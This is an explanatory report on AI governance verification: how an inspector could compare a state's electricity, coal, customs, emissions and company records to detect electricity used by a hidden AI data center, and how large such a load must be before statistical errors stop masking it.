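# Cross-checking a state's energy records to detect hidden electricity use by AI data centers

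## Why would a verifier compare a state's energy records with one another?

A verifier, meaning the state or international body that checks whether another state keeps an agreement, can compare that state's energy records to look for large electricity users that its government has left out of official figures. In AI governance, these users are data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies and states train and run AI systems. If governments agree to limit AI development, one of them might secretly build a data center and publish false electricity statistics to conceal the electricity it uses, which is called the hidden load. The verifier could compare those statistics with records of fuel imports, mining output, carbon emissions, equipment trade and company accounts, and look for discrepancies.

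### Limits on training and the search for undeclared sites

Developers train an AI system by running a very large number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialized chips. Several draft agreements set their limits in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies have already completed runs large enough to fall under the ban; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s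 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Inspectors can apply such rules only to chips they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the verifier two jobs: to confirm that declared computing follows the rules, and to confirm that no undeclared computing takes place. The second job includes confirming that nobody has a hidden AI data center.

A state can show an inspector a building it has declared, but it has no comparable way to show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes how verifiers deal with this problem. They start from the state's declarations, because these make concrete claims that a single discrepancy can refute, and they search separately for omissions. They also use any input that exists in a known and finite quantity, because the more of it a state has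 accounted for, the less remains for a secret project. The paper applies this reasoning to computing power, but it also holds for electricity, since a country can use only what it generates, imports or draws from storage.

### How much electricity the chips need

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. This figure is based on the data sheet for Nvidia's H100 server, so it covers the whole server but not the building's cooling plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip.

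Megawatts and gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW) measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. National statistics usually give the amount used over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, which is 8.76 TWh. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, running without a break, the conversion gives:

| H100 chips | Power (MW) | Electricity in a year (TWh) |
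|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 130 | 1.14 |
| about 770,000 | 1,000 | 8.76 |

Companies now plan single sites on the scale shown in the table's bottom row. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced the Hyperion data center, which has an expected capacity of 1 GW, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

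Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper limit on how large a secret site could be. They start from a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They judge that much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If each drew about as much power as an H100, together they would need roughly 1 GW.

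A hidden load could also be far smaller than that and still matter. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s would need about 32 MW instead of 130. Far fewer than 100,000 chips could breach the proposed limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At half that rate, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks while drawing 1.3 MW, a load in the same range as a large hospital's. National energy records can't reveal a violation of that size. They are useful for detecting the large, long-running projects that a state would need to stay near the frontier of AI. How large a project must be to show up depends on the measurement error in the records.

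### Why a single figure is weak evidence

Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for loads that are high, continuous and nearly flat between day and night. The search requires the utility's cooperation, which they note limits its use against an adversary. Where the state owns the utility, the state reads the meters, adds up the totals and decides what to publish. It can delete a 1 GW data center from the accounts or list it as an aluminum smelter, which also runs day and night. Either way, the verifier receives one number and has nothing to check it against. Asking for finer detail is of limited help, because the same office supplies it.

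However, a power station's construction and operation should also appear in other records. If it runs on coal, a mine produced the coal or a ship delivered it, and burning the coal releases carbon dioxide that belongs in the national emissions inventory. Someone manufactured the transformers, perhaps in another country, and some company paid for all of this. Many of these quantities are linked by accounting identities, which are equations that true records must satisfy. For example, generation plus net imports must equal consumption plus losses. A state that removes a data center from its consumption figures and changes nothing else breaks this equation. It can restore the balance by lowering its generation figures too, but then its power stations appear to have burned more fuel than their output required, so it must also adjust its fuel figures.

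In consistent falsification, a state changes several records together so that every identity among them still holds. A verifier who cross-checks records hopes that the state will eventually need to change an outside-held record that it cannot alter, such as the customs data of the country that sold it coal.

An obvious way to keep a data center's electricity use out of the utility's records is to power it from a private plant off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of concealment relatively straightforward at any scale. A gas-fired plant would still need gas and turbines, so fuel and trade records would remain somewhat useful. A small reactor would leave much less evidence in a state's records, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

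### Energy data in proposals for AI verification

Writers on AI verification have recommended monitoring electricity for some years, usually as one item on a list. An early example is *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), which describes ten methods. Energy monitoring, customs data analysis and financial intelligence are separate entries among the methods a state can use without the suspect's permission. For energy, the paper suggests obtaining grid data by espionage or measuring grid activity with devices, then estimating a site's computing from the energy it receives. Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. They propose comparing two kinds of record only for finance, where investigators would check large purchases of AI hardware against customs information.

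Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent that comes close to cross-checking. Economists have compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and used the discrepancies to suggest that the growth figures were too high. They treated the energy data as more trustworthy, presumably because officials had a stronger motive to inflate GDP than to alter electricity data. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because a state with a hidden data center has a motive to falsify the electricity data itself. The verifier therefore needs something else to check the electricity figures against. GDP and energy use are also much less closely linked than electricity generation and consumption, since an economy can grow while its energy use barely changes.

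Scher and Thiergart's long list of mechanisms includes "power grid analysis", with a few sentences on surveillance of grids and off-grid generation. Tracing money is a separate entry. They do not put much weight on either. They advise tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked on the proposal, repeats this advice in its *Summary* of the work, which mentions power draw only as a clue to what known chips are doing.

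Chip tracking works well for new chips but less well for chips that a state bought before the agreement and never declared. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore list power monitoring among the ways to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain tracking, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

Much of the detailed work on power concerns sites that the verifier already knows, so it doesn't help a verifier who has yet to locate a data center. Scher and Thiergart's "power accounting" compares the electricity a declared data center should need, given its chips, with what it draws. A surplus suggests undeclared chips. This is cross-checking within a single site, and even there they expect trouble where old chips are mixed with new ones. Baker and colleagues likewise include power meters inside AI data centers as one of six largely independent layers of verification, and treat open-source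 information as a less robust supplement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses how to recognize training from power measurements on a monitored cluster when the operator is trying to hide it. It cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

Harack and colleagues come nearest to comparing records for a whole country. They argue that even very coarse information about electric power can help reveal undisclosed data centers, because a verifier can use it to check a state's list of data centers for omissions. In the procedure they sketch, the inspected state contributes its declarations about the structure of its grid, and the verifier contributes its own estimates from satellites and other unilateral sources. A secure computation then tests specific claims against both without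 showing either side the other's data. The results could still leak information. A verifier could choose its inputs so that the answers expose the location of every major load, and the inspected state could learn how much the verifier is able to see. Harack and colleagues leave these problems to further study. Their procedure also compares only two accounts of the same grid and does not extend to coal, customs or emissions records.

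*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the widest range of records but is the least developed proposal. It is named after anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators piece together scattered traces of a transaction. The post proposes linking company registers, hardware procurement, customs shipments, building permits, electricity use, job advertisements, satellite images and water consumption in a single network. Its author calls the idea "very raw" and gives no rule for deciding when two records disagree. The suggested sources, which a chatbot supplied, are heavily weighted towards American agencies and commercial databases, and would be most useful in a country that publishes honestly.

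Koopmanschap and Barten classified the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five of the proposals include some form of power monitoring. The classification separately lists financial intelligence and the detection of illegal chip trade, but it has no category for reconciling one set of records with another. This literature thus comes close several times to the idea of comparing energy records with fuel, trade and emissions data, but does not develop it.

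### How far several checks add up

Most of these writers expect several methods to work better than one. Wasil and colleagues invoke the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each method has gaps that other methods cover. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheat with a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05) of getting past both, provided that the checks are independent.

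The proviso that the checks be independent is crucial for energy records. Suppose one ministry controls both the electricity and the fuel statistics, and can always falsify the easier record when it can falsify the harder one. The chance of evading both checks is then the same 5% as for the harder check alone, so the easier check adds nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten's favored pairing, power data with satellite images, avoids this problem because a statistical office cannot edit a photograph taken by another country's satellite. Two records from independent sources may be worth more than ten tables from one government. But records that must balance constrain a falsifier in a way that unrelated checks do not, because each false entry determines what the others have to be.

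### Detectability and cost

Whether a verifier can detect a lie is a separate question from how much the lie burdens the state. A verifier can detect a lie if the records it can see contradict one another by more than ordinary error could explain. That depends on how precise the records are and which of them the state can alter. To keep up a lie, the state has to rewrite tables every year, accept damage to its own planning when officials rely on false data, and run the risk that someone involved will talk.

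The amount of work needed to falsify records doesn't determine whether a verifier will detect the falsification. One official can understate coal imports by several million tonnes in a few minutes, and an exporter's customs data may expose it the same month. Rewriting a decade of generation, fuel and emissions statistics might occupy hundreds of people and still leave the verifier with records that agree perfectly. The extra work may deter the state, but the verifier has no discrepancy to show the other parties. One of the hundreds of people involved could defect and reveal the falsification, but comparing the records would not. A government prepared to spend billions of dollars on a secret data center may also regard the salaries of a few hundred statisticians as a small additional expense.

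## Which records have to agree, and how many must change to hide a load?

Energy statisticians compare a country's fuel and electricity figures every year, mainly to catch mistakes. Their main tool is the energy balance, a table in which energy supply must equal uses, losses and stock changes. The UK government's *Energy balance methodology note* derives this rule from the first law of thermodynamics. Energy can't be created or destroyed, so a complete table must account for all of it.

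The International Energy Agency (IEA) collects the figures for such tables from governments. The IEA's *Understanding and using the Energy Balance* (2017) explains that statisticians generally gather data on oil, gas, coal and other products independently and combine them afterwards. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, describes the combined table as a high-level check on the figures for each product. To use this check to detect a hidden load, a verifier needs to know which equations the figures must satisfy and which figures come from sources other than the inspected state.

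### From the mine to the user

Six equations connect a coal mine to the people and companies that use its energy. Oil and gas follow the same pattern.

- Coal mined + net imports − growth in stocks = coal burned
- Coal burned × power-plant efficiency = electricity generated
- Electricity generated + net electricity imports = consumption + losses
- Consumption = the sum of what all users take from the grid
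- An industry's electricity use = its output × electricity needed per tonne
- Carbon dioxide (CO₂) emitted = coal burned × a carbon factor

*Reference Approach* (Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues, 2006) sets out the standard fuel and emissions equations of climate accounting for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidelines governments follow when they count their emissions. It defines a country's apparent consumption of a fuel as production plus imports, minus exports, minus fuel for international shipping and aviation, minus any increase in stocks. To calculate emissions, it converts tonnes of fuel into units of energy, multiplies by the carbon in each unit, and subtracts carbon that doesn't burn as fuel, such as the carbon in bitumen or in the coke that steelworks use to turn ore into iron. Multiplying the remainder by 44/12, the ratio of the weight of a CO₂ molecule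 to that of its carbon atom, gives the CO₂.

Governments report electricity data on a form that the IEA, Eurostat and the United Nations share. The IEA's *Electricity and Heat Annual Questionnaire* (2025) starts from gross production, which operators measure at the generators' output terminals. The state then adds imports and subtracts exports, grid losses and the power stations' own use to get calculated consumption. It also reports observed consumption, which it obtains by surveying industry, transport and other users. The gap between the two figures is the residual, which statisticians call the "statistical difference", and the state has to explain any large one.

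On the same form, the state reports how much of each fuel the power stations burned, and the instructions require these amounts to match its separate returns for coal, oil, gas and renewables. An IEA analyst could therefore use a spreadsheet to find a mismatch between generation and fuel.

Private power plants belong in these tables too. The IEA calls a company that generates electricity mainly for its own use an autoproducer, and asks states to report all the electricity such companies generate and all the fuel they burn for it. The same equations therefore apply to a data center with its own gas plant as to one on the public grid.

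Far fewer records have to agree when electricity comes from dams, wind turbines, solar panels or nuclear reactors. Generation must still equal consumption plus losses, but there are no coal or gas purchases to check it against, and the emissions inventory doesn't change. A verifier would have to compare the generation figures with river flows, weather data or uranium accounts instead. The six equations are therefore most useful in countries that burn a lot of fossil fuel.

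### One gigawatt in coal and carbon

The calculation below is for a data center that draws 1 GW all year from a coal-fired grid. It assumes that the grid loses 5% of what the power stations send out, and that the stations burn 300 grams of standard coal for each kilowatt-hour. Standard coal is an accounting unit common in Chinese statistics, with an energy content of 29.3 megajoules per kilogram. At 300 grams, a plant converts about 41% of the coal's energy into electricity, close to the average that China reports for its coal-fired stations. The calculation also assumes that the coal contains 25.8 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, the IPCC's default value for ordinary power-station coal.

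| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1 GW × 8,760 hours | 8.76 TWh |
| Electricity sent out | 8.76 ÷ 0.95 | 9.2 TWh |
| Standard coal burned | 9.2 TWh × 300 g per kWh | 2.8 million tonnes |
| Energy in the coal | 2.8 million tonnes × 29.3 GJ per tonne | 81 million GJ |
| Carbon in the coal | 81 million GJ × 25.8 kg | 2.1 million tonnes |
| CO₂ emitted | 2.1 million tonnes × 44/12 | 7.7 million tonnes |

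Customs officers weigh real coal, which usually contains less energy than standard coal. The IEA defines sub-bituminous coal, a common power-station fuel, as having between 20 and 24 gigajoules per tonne, so the data center would need roughly 3.4 to 4.1 million tonnes of it. The verifier has to know a cargo's energy content to compare tonnes at the port with electricity at the power station. A wrong assumption about it has the same effect on the balance as missing coal.

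A gas plant would add less to the emissions inventory. At 55% efficiency, it would emit about 3.4 million tonnes of CO₂ to supply the same data center.

### Who holds each record

These records vary in accuracy and in how much control the state has over them. Treanton and colleagues report expert opinion that data on a given fuel are accurate to about ±5% in countries with well-developed statistics and about ±10% elsewhere. Electricity is easier to meter. The State Statistical Committee of Azerbaijan's *Brief methodological guidelines for compiling energy balances* advises statisticians to keep the residual below 1% for major supplies such as electricity and natural gas. But a small residual shows only that the figures are consistent with each other, and they could all still be wrong.

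| Record | Who keeps it | Who outside the state holds a version | Usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trade | Customs service | Exporting countries' customs services, shipping companies | About ±5% per fuel, or ±10% with weaker statistics |
| Mine output | Mining companies, energy ministry | Usually nobody | As for fuel trade, but worse where small mines go uncounted |
| Electricity generation and use | Utilities, grid operator | Neighboring countries, for cross-border flows only | Residual below 1% as a target |
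| Emissions inventory | Environment ministry | The UN climate secretariat, as the state submitted it | Two estimates usually within 5% of each other |
| Turbine and transformer trade | Customs service, the buyer | Manufacturers, exporting countries' customs services | No general figure |
| Company filings | Companies, financial regulators | Foreign stock exchanges, auditors and lenders, if the company has any | No general figure; amounts are in money |

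A foreign organization's copy of a record may repeat the state's own figures, so it is not necessarily an outside-held record. The IEA's *Electricity Information* (2026) gives electricity balances for 152 countries. Its 2024 figures come mainly from government submissions, with some estimates by IEA staff. If a government submits a false total, the IEA will generally publish it. The UN's copy of an emissions inventory has the same weakness.

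Mirror statistics, which are two countries' separate records of the same trade, are much more useful. The IEA's *Coal Information* (2022) includes coal exports by destination for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An OECD exporter's figure for coal sold to the inspected state comes from officials who don't work for that state. The IEA's *Electricity Information* (2024) likewise lists OECD countries' electricity trade with each partner, going back to 1960. But Indonesia, the largest exporter of power-station coal, is not an OECD member, so a verifier would have to ask its government for the data. China mines about nine-tenths of the coal it uses, and foreign customs records don't include that coal.

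Turbine and transformer records are weaker evidence of electricity use. A turbine's rating sets an upper limit on how much a power station can generate in a year, whereas fuel records let the verifier calculate how much it did generate. Reporting more generation than the turbines could produce would be an obvious error, but having idle turbines isn't suspicious. Company filings are also indirect evidence, since dividing a utility's revenue by its average price gives only a rough figure for its electricity sales, and only if the utility reports both honestly.

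The number of organizations behind each row also matters. The IEA's *Energy Statistics Manual* (2005) says that statisticians could once get detailed gas or electricity data from a single national utility but now have to survey tens or even hundreds of companies. This makes statisticians' work harder but helps a verifier, because a single state utility can change all of its figures at once.

### The check inside the emissions inventory

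The IPCC asks governments to estimate the CO₂ from burning fuel in two ways. The reference approach starts from the supply of fuel that the country mined, imported and took from storage. The sectoral approach adds up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned. According to Treanton and colleagues, the two estimates typically differ by 5% or less of the total carbon.

Treanton and colleagues also list the usual causes of larger gaps. Statisticians may have used the wrong energy content for a fuel, missed changes in consumers' stocks, or counted coal as fuel when a steelworks used it to make iron. Gas may have leaked from pipelines. The list also includes unrecorded fuel use, which matters especially to a verifier. If a state removed a secret data center's power station from its list of fuel users but left its import and mining figures alone, the sectoral estimate would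 fall below the reference estimate. They advise statisticians to investigate even small differences between supply and use if they run in the same direction year after year. A hidden data center that runs constantly would produce such a difference.

Two estimates can agree on the national total while differing more on particular fuels. The GHG Institute's *Review Report for New Zealand (Example)*, a sample inventory review, shows that New Zealand's sectoral estimate of total CO₂ for 2004 was 1.4% below its reference estimate. By fuel, the differences were 0.9% for liquids, −4.4% for solids and 7.4% for gas, and those for solids and gas partly canceled out. The differences in energy consumption were larger, reaching 35.8% for gas. The government gave reasons for these differences, and the reviewers did not treat them as signs of concealment. A verifier should still compare the two estimates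 fuel by fuel.

Treanton and colleagues call the two estimates independent, but they are independent only in method. One ministry may supply the data for both.

### Residuals and false data

Engineers who run chemical plants have a similar problem, because their flow meters never quite agree even though whatever enters a pipe junction must also leave it. Since the 1950s they have used data reconciliation to find the balanced set of flows that best fits the readings. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (Narasimhan and Bhatt, 2015) gives the algebra, which also works for a national energy balance.

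Let x be the list of true flows: coal mined, coal burned, electricity generated and so on. The balance equations then take the form

Ax = 0

where A is a table of coefficients with one row for each equation. The row for the electricity balance, for instance, has 1 under generation and −1 under both consumption and losses. Nobody observes x directly. The verifier sees the records y, which contain errors e:

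y = x + e

Multiplying the records by A gives the residuals. Because Ax is zero, the true flows drop out:

Ay = Ax + Ae = Ae

If the records are honest, the residuals are therefore all errors. To reconcile the records, an engineer finds the smallest adjustments that bring every residual to zero, giving more weight to a change in a precise record than to the same change in an imprecise one. The engineer barely changes the reading from a good electricity meter but may change a rough estimate of coal stocks a lot.

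Narasimhan and Bhatt tried this on a simulated loop of pipes with six flows and four balance equations. They added random errors to 1,000 sets of readings and reconciled them. With all six flows measured, reconciliation reduced the typical error by 28% to 61%, depending on the pipe. They then repeated this with only three flows measured. The readings of the flows into and out of the system could still be used to correct each other, because those two flows had to be equal. The third reading came from a pipe that carried fluid back around the loop. It couldn't be checked against the other two, so reconciliation didn't reduce its error.

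Engineers call a reading redundant if it could be calculated from the other readings. Only redundant readings can expose an error. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) explains that all statistical tests for large errors from faulty instruments depend on redundant data. National statistics contain less redundancy than they seem to. If a statistical office calculates household electricity use by subtracting every other use from the total, the table will balance whatever the other figures are, so the zero residual is no evidence that they are correct.

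Now suppose that the state adds a list of deliberate changes, a, to its records. The residuals become

Ay = Ae + Aa

A careless change makes Aa nonzero, which gives the verifier some chance of noticing. But if the state chooses its changes so that Aa = 0, the residuals are exactly what honest records would have produced. This is the algebraic form of consistent falsification, and no test that uses only these residuals can detect it. More precise meters don't help either, because they only shrink Ae, the measurement error's contribution to the residuals, and the falsification contributes nothing.

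Power-grid security researchers ran into the same problem. Grid operators compare overlapping readings from sensors across the network to throw out bad ones. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knew the network's configuration could insert false readings that would pass these checks. A grid attacker has to obtain this knowledge, whereas a state already knows how its own energy balance fits together.

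### Counting the changes

A hypothetical country illustrates how much a state has to alter. It generates all its electricity from coal, uses coal for nothing else and trades no electricity with its neighbors. It generates 100 TWh a year, loses 5% of it on the grid, and has a single 1 GW data center that it wants to hide. Its aluminum smelters need 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal. The table gives the honest values of the twelve figures the country publishes, and two false versions in which every equation still holds, apart from rounding.

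| Record | Honest | Total understated | Use misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mined (million tonnes) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Net coal imports (million tonnes) | 12.0 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| Growth in coal stocks (million tonnes) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Coal burned (million tonnes) | 30.0 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| CO₂ emitted (million tonnes) | 83.2 | 75.5 | 83.2 |
| Electricity generated (TWh) | 100.0 | 90.8 | 100.0 |
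| Grid losses (TWh) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total consumption (TWh) | 95.0 | 86.2 | 95.0 |
| Data centers (TWh) | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Aluminum smelters (TWh) | 15.0 | 15.0 | 23.8 |
| Aluminum output (million tonnes) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All other users (TWh) | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 |

A state that understates total consumption has to change seven of the twelve records: the data center's own entry, total consumption, losses, generation, coal burned, emissions and one source of coal, which in this version is imports. It therefore has to falsify customs data and the emissions inventory as well as the electricity statistics, and other people may hold their own records of imports and emissions.

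Misattributing electricity requires changing far fewer records than hiding its generation. The country truthfully reports that it generated 100 TWh and burned 30 million tonnes of coal, but lies about who used the electricity. It has to change only two records if it assigns the electricity to "all other users", or three if it assigns it to aluminum smelters, because their reported output must rise to match. Comparing fuel, customs and emissions data can't expose this lie because those figures are true, so the verifier has to check the users themselves.

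In the aluminum version, the verifier can at least look for the metal. Smelters that really used 23.8 TWh would have made almost 600,000 additional tonnes, which somebody must have bought or stored. The verifier has no similar test for offices and shops, because their electricity use has no fixed relation to any product.

The example also makes the verifier's task easier by giving data centers their own row. The IEA form has no such row. It puts data processing and hosting under "commercial and public services", together with shops, hotels, schools and hospitals, and military use under "not elsewhere specified". A state could therefore report a secret data center's electricity accurately, under the correct heading, and the verifier could not detect it from the energy balance. To get any evidence from the consumption side, an agreement would have to require a separate figure for data centers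 and a much finer breakdown of all other consumers.

Fuel records can be similarly ambiguous, because real countries also burn coal in cement kilns, steelworks and heating plants. A verifier who knows only the national coal total can't be sure how much went to power stations. The verifier can reliably trace electricity back to imports and emissions only if those other uses of coal can be checked as well.

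### What an outside-held record changes

If the coal exporters in this example give the verifier customs data showing 12 million tonnes, the state can no longer hide the load by reporting only 9.2 million tonnes of imports. But it could instead understate mine output by 2.8 million tonnes. The equations would still balance, and the state would still have to change only seven records.

In a country with no coal mines and with stockpiles that the verifier could measure, the verifier could use the same customs data to calculate how much coal was burned, and therefore also generation, losses and total consumption. An outside measurement of CO₂ emissions, if anyone could make one precise enough, would make this possible even in a country with mines, because the verifier could calculate the coal burned directly from it.

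*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) shows that power grid operators can detect all such attacks if they protect a set of "basic measurements", a smallest group of readings from which they can calculate all the rest. Protecting anything less leaves some attacks undetectable. Operators can also verify some of the underlying quantities independently instead of relying on protected sensors.

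In the example, seven independent equations link the twelve records: the coal balance, plant efficiency, emissions, the loss rate, the electricity balance, the sum of users and the electricity needed for aluminum. The state can therefore choose five figures freely, and the equations then determine the other seven. To rule out every consistent lie, a verifier would need five well-chosen records held by outsiders. It could use coal mined, coal imports, stock growth, aluminum output and the electricity used by everyone else. Five badly chosen records could still allow a consistent lie. Generation, losses, total consumption, coal burned and emissions all rise and fall together, so a verifier who knows one can calculate the other four and gains little from having all five.

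A verifier who only wants to know how much electricity data centers use needs only three figures. It can calculate total consumption, 95 TWh, from emissions, and the smelters' use, 15 TWh, from aluminum output. If it also has a trustworthy figure of 71.2 TWh for all other users, the remaining 8.8 TWh must have gone to data centers. The verifier could plausibly obtain the first two figures from outside the state, but the third is the sum of millions of electricity bills, and no foreign government or company holds a version of it. Without that figure, the verifier can't determine how the 80 TWh not used by smelters is divided between data centers and everyone else.

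An outside check on the total is still useful, though it can't replace the inspection. It prevents the state from leaving out the data center's electricity, so the state has to name a user for the missing 8.8 TWh, and an inspector can then ask to see that user.

Later work on grids deals with defenders who can protect only some of their sensors. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes a fast method for selecting which measurements to protect, because comparing every possible selection takes too long on a large grid. A national energy balance is small enough that computing time would hardly matter, but the verifier would have difficulty persuading exporters and neighboring states to share their data.

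Protecting some of the data can also improve the statistical tests. In simulations for *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), a detector that took account of which sensors were secure caught up to 30% more attacks than existing detectors of the same type, at the same false-alarm rate. That gain depends on neighboring points in a grid tending to have similar readings, so the percentage is a poor guide to what to expect with national statistics. But a verifier can still take account of which records are secure. When an exporter's customs data disagree with a ministry's table, the verifier shouldn't split the difference, as ordinary reconciliation might, because only the ministry had an opportunity to falsify its figure on the state's behalf.

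Unlike grid operators, who know the electrical properties of their own lines and can trust the coefficients in A, a verifier may have to take some coefficients, such as the efficiency of power stations, from the state it is checking. If outside records showed that the state in the example burned 30 million tonnes of coal, but it still reported only 90.8 TWh of generation, its power stations would appear to use 330 grams of standard coal per kilowatt-hour instead of 300. Their apparent efficiency would fall from 41% to 37%, which is unremarkable for older plants. The verifier would need its own evidence of their efficiency, from the companies that built them or from measurements on site, before it could treat the low generation figure as a contradiction.

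## How large must a hidden load be before the records show it?

If a state falsifies all its records so that they agree with each other, there is no residual. If it can't alter some of them, such as an exporter's customs data, the residual is about as large as the hidden load. The verifier then has to distinguish this residual from the errors that honest statisticians make. In a country as large as China, those errors can exceed the consumption of any data center yet built.

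### How much electricity a covert project might use

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, China hides the other 1.5% and trains a military AI on them.

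The group's median estimate of China's covert stock was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection, but this estimate is very uncertain. For a well-run diversion that began a year before the agreement, the group gave an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity. One branch of the scenario uses about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

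Chip smuggling suggests a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, in violation of American export controls. These chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and many may run in ordinary commercial data centers. But the estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can move without appearing in the seller's records. Epoch based it on indictments and investigative reporting rather than electricity data.

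The table converts these stocks to electricity at 1.3 kilowatts per H100. The last row is a projection from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) of how much electricity the leading AI supercomputer would need in June 2030 if past growth continued. The final column compares each load with China's 2025 electricity use of 10,368 TWh (People's Daily, *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025*).

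| Load | Chips | Power (GW) | Electricity in a year (TWh) | Share of China's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, one branch | 500,000 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 0.05% |
| Smuggled chips, median | 660,000 | 0.86 | 7.5 | 0.07% |
| Plan A, median | 1.5 million | 1.95 | 17.1 | 0.16% |
| Leading supercomputer, 2030 | 2 million newer chips | 9 | 79 | 0.76% |

Plan A's median stock would draw 1.95 GW, more than six times as much as xAI's Colossus, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes as the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, at about 300 MW. Cooling would add to the 1.95 GW, and newer chips would reduce it. The same paper finds that AI supercomputers' performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, less than the 1.6 that Scher and Thiergart cite for chips.

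### How large ordinary errors are

How large a hidden load must be depends on the combined error of the two figures the verifier compares. If it estimates generation from coal data and compares the result with the electricity the state reports, the coal figure is likely to be the less accurate of the two. Treanton and colleagues give ±5% for fuel data in countries with good statistics, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5% if ±5% is a 95% range, as is usual in emissions inventories. Adding a 0.5% error in the electricity figure raises this only to about 2.55%, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares (√(2.5² + 0.5²)).

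Estimates of power-station efficiency are another source of error. If China's grid ran entirely on coal and burned 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, an error of half a gram in that figure would produce a residual as large as Plan A's median load.

China's coal statistics have contained much larger errors than that. In 2015, after an economic census, the country's statisticians raised their figures for coal use in some earlier years by hundreds of millions of tonnes. Supplying Plan A's median load from coal would take only about 5 million tonnes of standard coal a year. The revision shows how large errors can be, but it doesn't imply that anyone had concealed the coal from foreign governments.

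So a 1% standard error for China's electricity total is a generous assumption, although it matches the maximum residual that Azerbaijan's statistical committee recommends.

### A test with a 5% false-alarm rate

A simple test gives the chance of detection. The verifier subtracts the state's reported consumption from its own estimate, which it has built from records the state can't alter. If the state is honest, the difference averages zero and has a standard error σ. If the state has left out a load h, the difference averages h instead. The verifier raises a flag when the difference exceeds 1.645σ, a threshold that an honest state's errors would cross 5% of the time if they follow a normal distribution. The chance of flagging a hidden load is then

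P = Φ(h/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The test is one-sided because the verifier is looking only for consumption that is missing from the official figures.

For China, a standard error of 1% is 104 TWh. Plan A's 17.1 TWh is 0.16 of that, so the probability of a flag is P = Φ(−1.48), or about 7%. The verifier would flag an honest China 5% of the time and a cheating China 7% of the time, so a flag would be almost no evidence of cheating.

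On a grid of 120 TWh, about the size of Kazakhstan's, the same load would be 14% of all consumption. A standard error of 1% would be 1.2 TWh, so the load would be 14 standard errors and the verifier would be practically certain to flag it. Even with a standard error of 5%, the verifier would flag it 89% of the time.

| Grid | Standard error | Plan A load in standard errors | Chance of a flag | Load needed for a 95% chance |
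|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 10,368 TWh | 2.5% | 0.07 | 6% | 97 GW |
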